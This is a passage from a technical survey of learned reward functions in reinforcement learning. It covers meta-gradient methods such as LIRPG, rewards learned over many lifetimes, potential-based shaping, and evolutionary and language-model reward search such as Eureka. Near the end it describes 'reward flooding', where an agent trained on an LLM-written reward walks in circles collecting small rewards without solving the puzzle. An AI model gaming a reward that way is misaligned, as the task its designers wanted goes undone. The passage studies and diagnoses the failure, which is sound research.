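The agent with the learned reward scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and on 9 of them the gain was more than ten percent on a scale normalized by human scores. Zheng and colleagues also compared the learned reward with a constant bonus of 0.01 for every step the agent stays alive. The learned reward did better on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

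For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of w and four values of another setting and plotted the best result, but they used one default configuration for plain A2C. Choosing the best of up to 24 noisy results would produce some apparent improvement even if the learned reward did nothing. They also did not test whether a better learning rate would have helped A2C as much. The 15 out of 15 result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially for the six games with small gains.

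There is some evidence that the intrinsic reward did more than favour certain actions. Zheng and colleagues froze a trained agent and its reward, then recorded another 100,000 steps of play. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied considerably during a game, so it depended on the situation. The reward could still have worked partly by changing the size of the updates.

Their second set of experiments used PPO, another policy-gradient method, to train five simulated bodies to move in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. To make the task reward harder to learn from, the researchers accumulated it and delivered the total every 10, 20 or 40 steps, while the intrinsic reward was available at every step. They did ten runs of 1 million steps in each environment. This comparison is fairer than the Atari one because the LIRPG settings were the same for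 all five bodies.

With a delay of 20 steps, the learned reward clearly improved performance on four of the five bodies and made it worse on Ant. It also beat a survival bonus on four bodies and roughly matched it on HalfCheetah, even though the researchers had picked the best of four bonus sizes for each body.

In one variant, the policy trained only on the intrinsic reward, while the outer level still used the task reward to adjust the intrinsic one. This agent did about as well as the agent trained on both rewards in three of the five environments, worse on Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah. A survival bonus alone could not have produced these results, since it contains no information about moving forward. The learned reward must therefore have captured a good deal of the task, and rescaling the task reward cannot explain the result.

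### Tuning the return instead

The same derivation works for anything that affects the policy update. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) left the rewards unchanged and tuned two numbers that control how the agent adds them up, the discount factor γ and the parameter λ. A low γ often speeds up early learning but can leave the agent short-sighted. The parameter λ sets how much the agent relies on rewards it has received rather than its own estimates of future value.

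After one update, Xu and colleagues score the new policy on separate experience, using a fixed reference discount, and differentiate that score with respect to γ and λ. Their general method can also keep a fading record of how earlier updates depended on γ and λ. They turned this off in the Atari experiments, so the gradient there accounted for only one update, as in LIRPG.

IMPALA, a strong existing agent, was trained on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The table gives the median score as a percentage of human performance. Under "human starts", test games begin from positions taken from human play, and under "no-op starts", they begin with a random number of idle moves. The discount in each column is the agent's own when γ is fixed, and the outer level's reference discount when γ is learned.

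| What the outer level tunes | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Learning γ improved scores in every column. With human starts, raising the fixed discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 gained 67.5 percentage points, more than the 56 points that learning γ then added. The reference discount also affected the scores, so the designer still had to choose it well. The scores were measured after a fixed amount of training, so they only partly reflect learning speed.

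Xu and colleagues also found that changing the return during training can make the agent's value estimates inaccurate, because an estimate learned under a low γ is wrong once γ rises. They therefore gave the policy and value networks the current γ and λ as extra inputs. In a version that learned only γ, removing this input cut the human-start score from 267.9% to 183%, below the 211.9% of the agent whose return was fixed. LIRPG may have the same problem because its reward changes throughout training, and Xu and colleagues point out that it does not give its networks this kind of information.

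They also criticize LIRPG for using the same experience to update the policy and to judge the update, because this correlates the noise in the two steps. In the bandit, suppose the agent makes one pull at φ = 0 and uses it for both steps. A pull of the first arm moves the policy towards that arm and then counts as evidence that the move was good. The meta-gradient estimate averages about 0.118, twice the 0.059 it averages when a fresh pull is used to judge the update. If both steps share 80 independent pulls, the error falls to about 1%. LIRPG's Atari updates each used 80 steps from 16 parallel games, but neighbouring steps in a game are not independent, so the error there could be larger.

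Wang, Ye and Liu (2019), in *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum*, gave the outer level much more freedom by replacing the powers of γ with weights from a neural network that reads the whole episode. They trained the network with the same chain rule as LIRPG. One test was an 8 by 8 maze with four closed rooms connected by portals, where the agent received a small penalty for each step and a reward of 1 at the exit. With the learned return, the agent solved the maze much faster than plain A2C, and the network had put almost all the weight on the final reward.

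Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the exit reward no longer shrinking as it propagates back to the start. This can't account for much along the correct path, because 13 discounts at γ = 0.99 still leave 88% of the reward. Discounting matters more early in training. If an agent wanders for 300 steps before it finds the exit, only about 5% of the reward reaches its first move, and the step penalties outweigh it.

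In tests on 12 Atari games, the learned return brought large benefits in games with late rewards, such as Frostbite, where the agent takes about 180 steps to get its first reward. In games with frequent rewards, it helped in some and hurt in others. Wang and colleagues reported the best of 12 settings, with three runs each, so these results have the same selection problem as LIRPG's. The flexible return also may not satisfy the Bellman equation, so methods such as Q-learning may not work with it.

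### Meta-gradients since 2025

Researchers still use LIRPG as a component. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) adds it to PPO for teams of agents, both alone and with a novelty bonus that doesn't depend on the task. A grid search over the three reward weights, which had to sum to 1, selected 0.495 for the task reward, 0.01 for LIRPG's reward and 0.495 for the novelty bonus, going by the order in which the paper lists them. LIRPG's reward has about a fiftieth of the task reward's weight, a ratio within the range that Zheng and colleagues searched on Atari.

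*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies learned shaping to language models. Normally, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the language model's answers. This method learns a shaping function over a varied set of prompts and adds it to that score. The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want, so it is a less reliable task reward than a game score.

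Other recent work uses separate data for the two levels, as Xu and colleagues recommended. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. It tunes a coefficient in the policy update by meta-gradient, using one batch of data to make the update and another to evaluate it.

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, differentiate through several updates to adjust a base policy rather than the reward. Starting from this shared base policy, the algorithm trains one exploratory policy on each of a set of fixed intrinsic rewards for five updates. It then measures each resulting policy's task return and passes the gradient back through all five updates to the base policy. This moves the base policy toward parameters from which five exploratory updates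 lead to high task reward.

In the paper's two-dimensional example, the best point for the task is (0, 0), but the intrinsic reward pulls towards (0, −2). The base policy moves to a point from which the exploratory updates end at (0, 0). The useful policy is therefore the one reached after the exploratory updates, and the base policy need not be good at the task. Cho and Tran report that on sparse-reward tasks their method performs better and needs less experience than the methods they compared it with. Each change to the base policy requires new experience for every intrinsic reward at each of the five updates.

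The largest project learns the whole learning rule, not only the reward or the return. In DiscoRL, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, a neural network defines the loss from which agents learn their policies and predictions. Many agents train in parallel with this shared network, and meta-gradients from their performance improve it. A rule learned on 57 Atari games also worked on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two sets of environments not used in its training. Oh and colleagues report that their rules match or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that training on more environments makes the rule stronger.

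*GREMLIN* (2026) repeats the procedure at a much smaller scale, with 32 agents at a time and lifetimes 200 times shorter than DiscoRL's. Training the rule took about 616 hours of GPU time and 224.8 million steps, 43.0 million of which came from separate runs to measure the agents' performance. The researchers limited the size of each agent's meta-gradient to keep a single update from changing the rule too much. They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents for 4 million steps each.

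## Can a reward learned over many lifetimes teach new learners?

LIRPG tunes its reward while a single agent trains, so that agent has already done much of its learning by the time the reward is useful. A designer who expects to train many agents can instead tune a reward over many complete training runs, then give the finished reward to untrained agents.

Zheng and colleagues (2020) used gradients to learn a reward over many lifetimes. At the start of each lifetime, an agent with random policy weights is given a random task from a family of related tasks. The agent learns until the lifetime ends, when its policy is discarded and only the reward's parameters φ carry over to the next lifetime. The outer level adjusts φ to maximize J(φ), the expected lifetime return.

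### Why the whole lifetime counts

Random ABC, one of the paper's task families, illustrates the effect of this objective. The agent is in a 5 by 5 room with three objects, and reaching any of them ends the episode. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, the researchers draw a value between −1 and 1 for object A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C.

An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, or 12.5 over the lifetime if we ignore discounting, while one that always goes to A earns 0 on average. But an agent that tries A once, tries C once and then sticks with the better one can expect about 0.396 in each of the 48 remaining episodes, for a lifetime total of about 19.3.

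An outer level that scores only the current episode ranks C above A and never finds this plan. Scoring only the final policy encourages the agent to find the better object, but not to find it early.

The agent's policy receives only the room as input, so it has no memory of what it tried in the last episode. Zheng and colleagues put that memory in the reward function, a recurrent neural network that keeps an internal state as it processes the lifetime's history of states, actions, task rewards and episode endings. The policy trains only on this network's output, so the task reward affects it indirectly, as an input to the reward network and through the outer level's score.

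The meta-gradient has the same structure as LIRPG's:

∇J(φ) = E[ G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · dθ/dφ ].

Here dθ/dφ is the effect of the reward's parameters on the policy's current weights, and G_t is the task reward from time t to the end of the lifetime. An exact calculation of dθ/dφ would go back through every update so far, of which there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues go back through five. They also train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V_life, to predict the task reward still to come from the history h:

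G_t ≈ r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n} + γⁿV_life(h_{t+n}).

If the agent tries A and finds it is worth 0.9, V_life should rise immediately, so the outer level can credit the visit without waiting for the later episodes. The truncation still leaves out a reward's direct effect on the policy more than five updates later. The outer discount of 0.99 per step also limits the objective's horizon, since a task reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value. A hundred steps cover at least ten episodes in Random ABC, but may cover only one in tasks with long episodes.

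### What the reward came to encode

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward for each of four gridworld families, with 64 lifetimes in parallel and 200,000 updates to the reward. They then tested each reward on new agents and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Task family | What the agent has to find out | Episodes per lifetime | Longest episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty Rooms | Which cell in four rooms holds an invisible goal | 200 | 100 steps |
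| Random ABC | Which of three objects is worth most | 50 | 10 steps |
| Key-Box | Which of three boxes is worth most, and that it needs a key to open them | 5,000 | 100 steps |
| Non-stationary ABC | Which object is best now, when A and C swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | 10 steps |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward or with a bonus for rarely visited states, which kept drawing them away from the goal after they had found it. The learned reward could stop encouraging exploration at that point because every training lifetime had exactly one goal.

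In Random ABC, new agents came close to a hand-written strategy of trying A, then C, then repeating the better one. In one lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the intrinsic reward favoured A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third, and discouraged visits to B throughout. In Key-Box, agents with the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward did nearly as well as possible. The key, boxes and agent start in new places each episode, giving more than 3 billion states, so the reward network could not simply have memorized what to do in each.

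The reward learned for Non-stationary ABC turned negative a few episodes before the values swapped. This made the agent's policy more random, and the agent then adapted faster to the new values. This benefit depends on the swap always coming on schedule. Without a swap, the agent would lose reward at that point and gain nothing.

Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method. Without the lifetime history as an input, the reward did much worse. Replacing the lifetime objective with the return of a single episode hurt performance in every family except Empty Rooms. This fits the Random ABC arithmetic, where trying A looks bad when only one episode counts.

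The agents with the task reward or the novelty bonus had no knowledge from earlier lifetimes, so beating them doesn't show that a reward is the best place to store such knowledge. MAML and RL² are fairer comparisons. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt in a few updates, and RL² trains a recurrent policy that uses its lifetime history to adapt. RL² performed better than the learned reward, partly because its policy could already move around the grid. Agents with the learned reward had to learn that first, but they eventually did about as well as RL² and better than MAML.

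### New actions and new learners

The case for storing knowledge in a reward is stronger when the new learner differs from the old ones. In separate tests in Random ABC, Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls so that left meant right and up meant down, gave it four extra diagonal moves, and replaced the policy-gradient learner with Q-learning. The learned reward remained useful in all three cases. They attributed this to the reward being based on changes of state rather than particular actions. RL² and MAML did poorly with the reversed controls, and neither can directly reuse its policy with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

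These tests all took place in one small room where the agent's goal stayed the same. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize earlier work for testing transfer so little. They used an evolutionary search to train both reward networks and complete artificial environments for agents to practise in. For the reward networks, the score to minimize was

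n + w max(0, C_solved − C_final),

where n is the number of training steps, C_solved is the return that counts as solving the task, C_final is the return the agent reached, and w sets the penalty for falling short. This measures speed even more directly than lifetime return does.

Their results with artificial environments for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, suggest that a training signal transfers better when it is tuned on agents with varied settings. Environments that the search had tuned on agents with one fixed group of settings gave the worst results when new agents had different learning rates and network sizes. Results were much more consistent when the search gave each training agent random settings. Varying the settings might also help with the problem Booth and colleagues found, that rewards can overfit to a particular algorithm, but this experiment tested learned environments,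 not learned rewards.

### Learning a potential for a family of tasks

In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) restrict the learned reward to potential-based form. The ideal potential V∗ differs from task to task, so they train a network to provide a good initial estimate of V∗ for any task in a family. The tasks must share a state space but can have different actions.

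The network outputs a state value V and a score A for each action, and combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, b),

where the maximum runs over all actions b. The best action's Q is therefore exactly V(s). As Q approaches Q∗, V approaches V∗, and Zou and colleagues use V as the potential. For each training task, the algorithm takes one Q-learning step from the shared weights ψ to task-specific weights ψ_i. It then adjusts ψ to reduce the average squared difference between Q_ψ and Q_ψi. Neither learning speed nor task return appears in this outer objective. The method relies on the argument that a potential close to V∗ gives the agent immediate feedback on its actions.

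Zou and colleagues trained the potential on CartPole tasks with pole lengths between 0.25 and 5, then tested it on 40 new tasks with five random seeds. When the new agent started from the whole shared network and kept adjusting the potential, its median return reached the maximum of 200 after 4 updates. An agent that started from the same weights but adapted as in MAML, without shaping, took 8 updates. Starting both agents from Zou and colleagues' weights isolates the benefit of shaping quite well, but it means the agent without shaping was not a fully trained MAML.

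The frozen potential also helped learners that started with random weights. With shaping, DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, reached a return of 200 while the unshaped version was still below that. The potential also helped DDPG, which chose a continuous force instead of pushing left or right by a fixed amount. Without shaping, DDPG's returns first fell below 25. Shaping also sped up learning on grid mazes, where the agent received a reward only at the goal. The training set was 800 open 10-by-10-cell maps in one experiment and 4,000 8-by-8-cell maps with obstacles in the other.

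Even if the potential is a bad guess, the invariance theorem guarantees that the frozen shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reward of Zheng and colleagues has no such guarantee, and their policy never trains on the task reward directly. *HMRL* (2020) also learns a potential, but defines it over an encoding of states that several environments share. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* allows a more flexible shaping function and penalizes it for departing from potential-based form.

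A potential that depends only on the current state cannot tell an agent to try A because it hasn't tried A yet. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, remove this limit by defining the potential over the whole history h:

F(h_t) = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}).

Lidayan and colleagues treat a learning algorithm as a policy that chooses actions based on everything it has seen, and prove that this shaping never changes which algorithm is best over a lifetime. This guarantee applies when an outer level optimizes the learning algorithm. For an ordinary learner, they prove that the final policy is safe if the potential is also bounded and never decreases. They also split the value of a situation into the value of the information gathered so far and the value of the current position judged without that information. In Random ABC, the first part includes knowing what A is worth, and the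 second includes standing next to C.

### Training the reward as an agent

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, avoid differentiating through the learner by making the reward function a reinforcement learning agent too. This agent receives the learner's history, and its action at each step is the learner's reward. It trains with PPO to increase task return over the learner's lifetime, treating the learner's updates as part of an unpredictable environment.

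The learner can then use any algorithm. In these experiments it was also PPO, which made two rounds of updates per lifetime, each with 64 passes over 16 batches of data. A full meta-gradient would therefore have to go back through 2,048 gradient steps. Without that gradient, the outer level gets a noisier signal, because it must estimate by trial and error how rewards affect learning.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each lifetime had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. During training, the outer level scored learners with detailed hand-written rewards, but the reward network received only a signal of whether the arm had succeeded. The researchers trained the network separately on reaching a position, closing a door and pressing a button, with 50 variations of each task for training and 50 for testing.

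On all three, new agents succeeded more often with the learned reward than with the hand-written one. With only the success signal, they made little or no progress. Success rates were as high on new variations as on the training ones. The results come from three runs of the learned reward and five of the others. Pappalardo and colleagues did not compare the method with meta-gradients, so the results don't show whether it is better.

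In a harder test, the researchers trained one reward on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. The learned reward still improved random policies on the new tasks, but success rates were considerably lower than on the training tasks. *Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports better transfer. A reward agent trained on several tasks helped new learners on unseen tasks even when it was frozen, and they learned even faster if it kept training.

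A reward that works in one environment is not generally guaranteed to work when the environment changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two rewards can have the same expected value for every action in one environment, yet differ arbitrarily in another wherever the transition probabilities differ. Suppose that during training, moving right always takes the agent to the next cell. The reward for moving right and falling into a pit then has no effect on training, so the outer level can leave it at any value. If the floor later becomes slippery, moving right can land the agent in the pit, and that value will affect what it learns. Training across varied environments reduces the problem, but only for the variations it includes.

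### A reward, a policy or an update rule?

DiscoRL stores what it learns in the update rule. Its agents' predictions start with no set meaning, and meta-learning determines what they represent. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's policy would soon be. A second version of the rule, Disco103, was learned from ProcGen and DMLab-30 as well as Atari. It was then used to train agents on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to learn the rule.

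Such a rule still takes the task reward as an input, so it can serve agents with very different goals. The learned reward for Random ABC encodes that B is always bad, which is useful only in that family of tasks. However, a learned reward can be used in an existing algorithm, whereas an agent that uses DiscoRL must produce the outputs that its rule requires.

*GREMLIN* trained its own rule on 16 randomly generated games, then tested new agents on six standard tasks with both that rule and Disco103. The table shows the average return of five agents after 4 million steps.

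| Task | Untrained rule | Rule trained on random games | Disco103 | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six. The agents here were small networks whose input was a few numbers or the game's memory, while DiscoRL trained on images with lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about Disco103 at full scale, but it shows that a rule can lose its advantage in conditions far from those it was trained in.

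Disco103 also keeps a memory of the agent's learning so far, much as the reward of Zheng and colleagues does. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) repeatedly erased this memory while agents learned Catch, a simple ball-catching game. Agents with the memory learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, while those without it needed a multiplier of at least 1. Luo also reversed the controls partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared when both could store the same amount of past experience.

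Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of *what* to do and a policy as knowledge of *how* to do it. If the new agent has the same body and a similar task, a policy is the better choice because it works immediately, whereas the agent must first learn from a reward. *DrS* (2024) gives the main reason to keep a reward, which is that a designer can use it to train a new policy when the environment's dynamics change, and this may be more efficient than adapting the old policy. A potential falls between a reward and a policy. For a table-based learner it is equivalent to a set of starting values, but it can also be transferred to a learner without a table, as when Zou and colleagues moved theirs from DQN to DDPG.

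Pappalardo and colleagues also tried learning something closer to an update rule than a reward is. PPO normally uses rewards to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average. They trained a network to supply that number directly. This did slightly better than learning a reward, but the gain was statistically significant only on button pressing and on the ten training tasks of the harder test. The learned advantage transferred no better to new kinds of task. A designer can also revise several components together. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to revise reward shaping along with the agent's observations, learning targets and objective.

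## Can good rewards be found by search, including search by language models?

Unlike a meta-gradient, a search requires only a score for each reward it tries. The exhaustive searches on Hungry-Thirsty tried every reward on a grid, which becomes impossible when a reward has more than a few adjustable parts. Later methods use the scores so far to decide what to try next:

1. Propose K rewards.
2. Train an agent on each of them.
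3. Score each agent, or its whole training run, on the task.
4. Keep the best rewards and vary them to get K new ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and return the reward with the highest score.

Search works with any learning algorithm and any form of reward, including a program with conditions and memory. The score can be as simple as a win or a loss, and it can cover a long training run, whereas LIRPG's gradient covers a single update. Search requires N × K training runs, and each run produces one number to guide it.

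That number is also noisy, because the same reward gives different results with different random seeds. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 16 scores will then be about 9 points too high on average. To get a fair estimate, the designer has to train new agents on the winning reward.

### Evolving reward programs

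In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) applied genetic programming, which breeds new programs from the better existing ones, to Hungry-Thirsty. Each candidate program computed a reward from the agent's state, and its score was the agent's lifetime fitness, which favours early learning.

When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best one beat the best reward from the exhaustive search, which had been limited to a coarse set of values. Adding the agent's position made the search space much larger. Progress lagged until about the tenth generation, but the final reward was slightly better. Adding two or four random numbers as distractions slowed the search only a little.

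In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say such a search may be especially useful when the agent faces a range of environments, when the environment changes over time, or when the agent's lifetime is short. A cataloguer's note on the paper describes the gains as slight in unchanging worlds and larger in the other two cases. A lifetime score should favour fast learning more strongly when lifetimes are short, because a reward that saves 5,000 steps of learning saves half of a 10,000-step lifetime but only 7% of a 75,000-step one.

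### Searching for curiosity

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for reward programs that learn. One existing example, random network distillation, passes each new state through two neural networks. One network keeps its random starting weights, and the other learns to match the first network's output. The reward is the difference between the two outputs, which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent returns to them.

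Alet and colleagues built a small programming language that could express this and several other published methods. Each program could use at most seven operations, which included neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbour lookups. About 52,000 programs remained after they removed duplicates and programs whose networks could minimize their loss without looking at the input.

Testing all the programs in hard environments would have taken decades of GPU time. The researchers instead started with a simple grid room and scored each program by how many different cells the agent visited. They stopped a run when it fell clearly behind the leaders. They also predicted each program's score from the operations it contained. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the real scores, but the researchers estimated that they could skip half the programs and still find 88% of the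 top 1%. The search took 13 GPU days.

The score in this stage measured exploration, and the room had no task. The winning program had only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows, and gives a high reward when that prediction changes a lot from one state to the next. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of it.

A separate search, on a lunar-landing task, looked for a way to combine the intrinsic reward i with the task reward r over a lifetime of T steps. For small i, the best of 2,500 candidates is approximately

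r̂ = i² + (1 − t/T) i + (t/T) r.

The agent therefore starts with curiosity alone and gradually switches to the task reward.

Alet and colleagues then tested the top 16 programs on two simulated bodies not used in the search, Hopper and Ant. They measured the average task reward over all episodes, so early learning counted. The range for the mean on Ant was 67.5 to 80.0 with the discovered programs, 67.4 to 98.8 with three published curiosity methods, and −95.3 to −39.9 with constant or random bonuses. The ordering on Hopper was similar. Each program had only two trials, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference between the discovered and published methods. Still, the results show that a program chosen in one grid room can be useful for very different bodies.

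### Changing rewards during training

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) searched for rewards without starting a new training run for each candidate. Their agents played capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, where the team with more flag captures after five minutes wins. The only task reward was the match result, which came after thousands of actions. The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and each agent had its own adjustable reward for every kind.

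Thirty agents trained at the same time by playing with and against each other. The outer level replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, then randomly changed the copies' event rewards and settings such as the learning rate. Each copy kept what the original agent had learned, so the outer level could test new rewards without training an agent from scratch.

The outer score was the chance of winning at that point in training. This score favours quick improvement, because a slow agent may be eliminated before the benefits of its reward appear. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness as a limitation.

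Agents that trained only on wins and losses learned nothing. With hand-tuned event rewards, the best baseline levelled off below strong human players, while the full agents surpassed them. On average, two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than two of the full agents. Two professional game testers won 25% of games against a fixed pair of agents, even after 12 hours of practice. The full agents also differed from the baseline in network and training scheme, so this gap does not measure the benefit of the learned rewards alone.

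At the start of training, the agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag doubled.

### Selecting rewards for generalization

A search can also aim for a reward that makes the agent cope with new conditions. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* considers a designer who can train in one environment but receives only a score from the others, for instance because clients will not share their data. Its method, GERS, uses the training reward

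r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a),

where φ lists the normalized state variables and actions, and ν gives each a weight between −5 and 5. An algorithm called CMA-ES proposes the weights. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by score, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones.

GERS starts with an agent that has trained on the ordinary reward for 30 million steps. In each of up to 100 rounds, it makes 60 copies of the agent and trains each for 81,920 steps on a different reward. It then scores the copies on 25 validation environments and starts the next round from the best one. A full search takes about 490 million steps. The environments differ in two physical properties, usually torso mass and floor friction, which the researchers multiply by factors from 0.1 to 3.

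The table shows average returns in 100 new test environments over five trials. Domain randomization trained directly in the 25 validation environments as well as the original one, so it had much more information than GERS.

| Task | Ordinary reward, one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
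| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, and none could have been with only five trials per method. The smallest p-value this rank test can give with that many trials is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. GERS reached that smallest value against the ordinary reward on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, meaning every GERS run beat every run with the ordinary reward.

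It is less clear that the reward caused the improvement. GERS repeatedly picks the best of 60 agents by validation score, and this selection could find an agent that copes with new conditions even if the reward never changed. Running the same procedure with a fixed reward would settle the question, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not do this.

Searching for rewards that generalize can give a different result from searching for rewards that speed up learning. Suppose that with one reward, an agent scores 900 in its training environment after a million steps, but only 500 when the friction changes. With another, it needs three million steps but scores 850 under the new friction. A search based on learning speed would select the first reward, even though the second does better in validation.

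Policy invariance suits a designer who wants faster learning, but a designer who wants generalization may need to change the optimal policies, since the best policy in the training environment may rely on details that differ in other environments. GERS's reward can change the optimal policies because it is not potential-based.

Learning speed still affects GERS's score because each copy trains only briefly. The researchers think these short runs made the rankings noisy, which kept CMA-ES from converging. Longer runs would give more accurate rankings but might make the agents overfit to the training environment.

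### Language models as reward writers

CMA-ES adjusts the numbers in a formula a person chose, whereas a language model can rewrite the formula. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, and asked it for a reward function in Python. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 functions, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4 then received the best function, with a text summary of how the task score and the value of each term in the function had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds, for a total of 80 candidates, and *Eureka* ran five searches per task.

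Eureka's rewards did at least as well as expert-written ones on all 9 tasks from one set and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%. The abstract gives the same figure for the share of tasks on which Eureka "outperforms" human experts, so the figure appears to include ties. The average normalized improvement was 52%. The learner's settings had been chosen to suit the expert rewards, which favoured the humans, but Eureka could try many rewards against the task score, while the human reward for each task was fixed.

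The feedback was important. When GPT-4 received only task scores, without the values of the separate reward terms, the average normalized score on the first set fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 reward functions at once also gave worse results than writing 16 in each of two rounds.

Eureka selects for success at the task, and its final evaluation takes the best of 10 checkpoints from each training run. Two rewards that both reach 90% success therefore score the same, even if one gets there at the first checkpoint and the other at the last. A lifetime score would rank the faster one higher. The task score can also miss qualities people care about. When a person wrote the feedback for a simulated humanoid, the humanoid ran a bit slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its safer and steadier gait.

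Since then, researchers have changed both the feedback and what the language model searches over. CARD (2025), as described in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), refines reward code using training feedback and preferences between trajectories. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward code for robot navigation in three stages and gives the language model several performance measures for each candidate. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the reward and the agent's observations together, because a better reward may not help an agent that lacks the information to act on it. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies REvolve, a method that evolves rewards in several separate populations, to the learner's update rule. These projects address different problems,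 so their results do not show which search method is strongest.

### Diagnosing and repairing bad rewards

Wang and colleagues studied why rewards written by language models fail. Most of their tests used MiniGrid puzzles, where an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal before it gets any reward. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an extra reward for each puzzle, and a PPO agent trained on it.

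Two kinds of failure recurred. In *reward flooding*, small frequent rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. In the second kind, the language model made errors about the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the extra reward was too small to guide the agent.

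To repair a reward, the system first trains an agent on it for 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the system warns the language model that the agent may be collecting reward without finishing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, the system warns that the extra reward may be too weak. The language model can revise the code up to three times, and a new agent then trains for 3,000 episodes. The table gives success rates over the last 100 episodes, averaged over 10 runs.

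| Puzzle | No extra reward | First attempt | After repair | Written by a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

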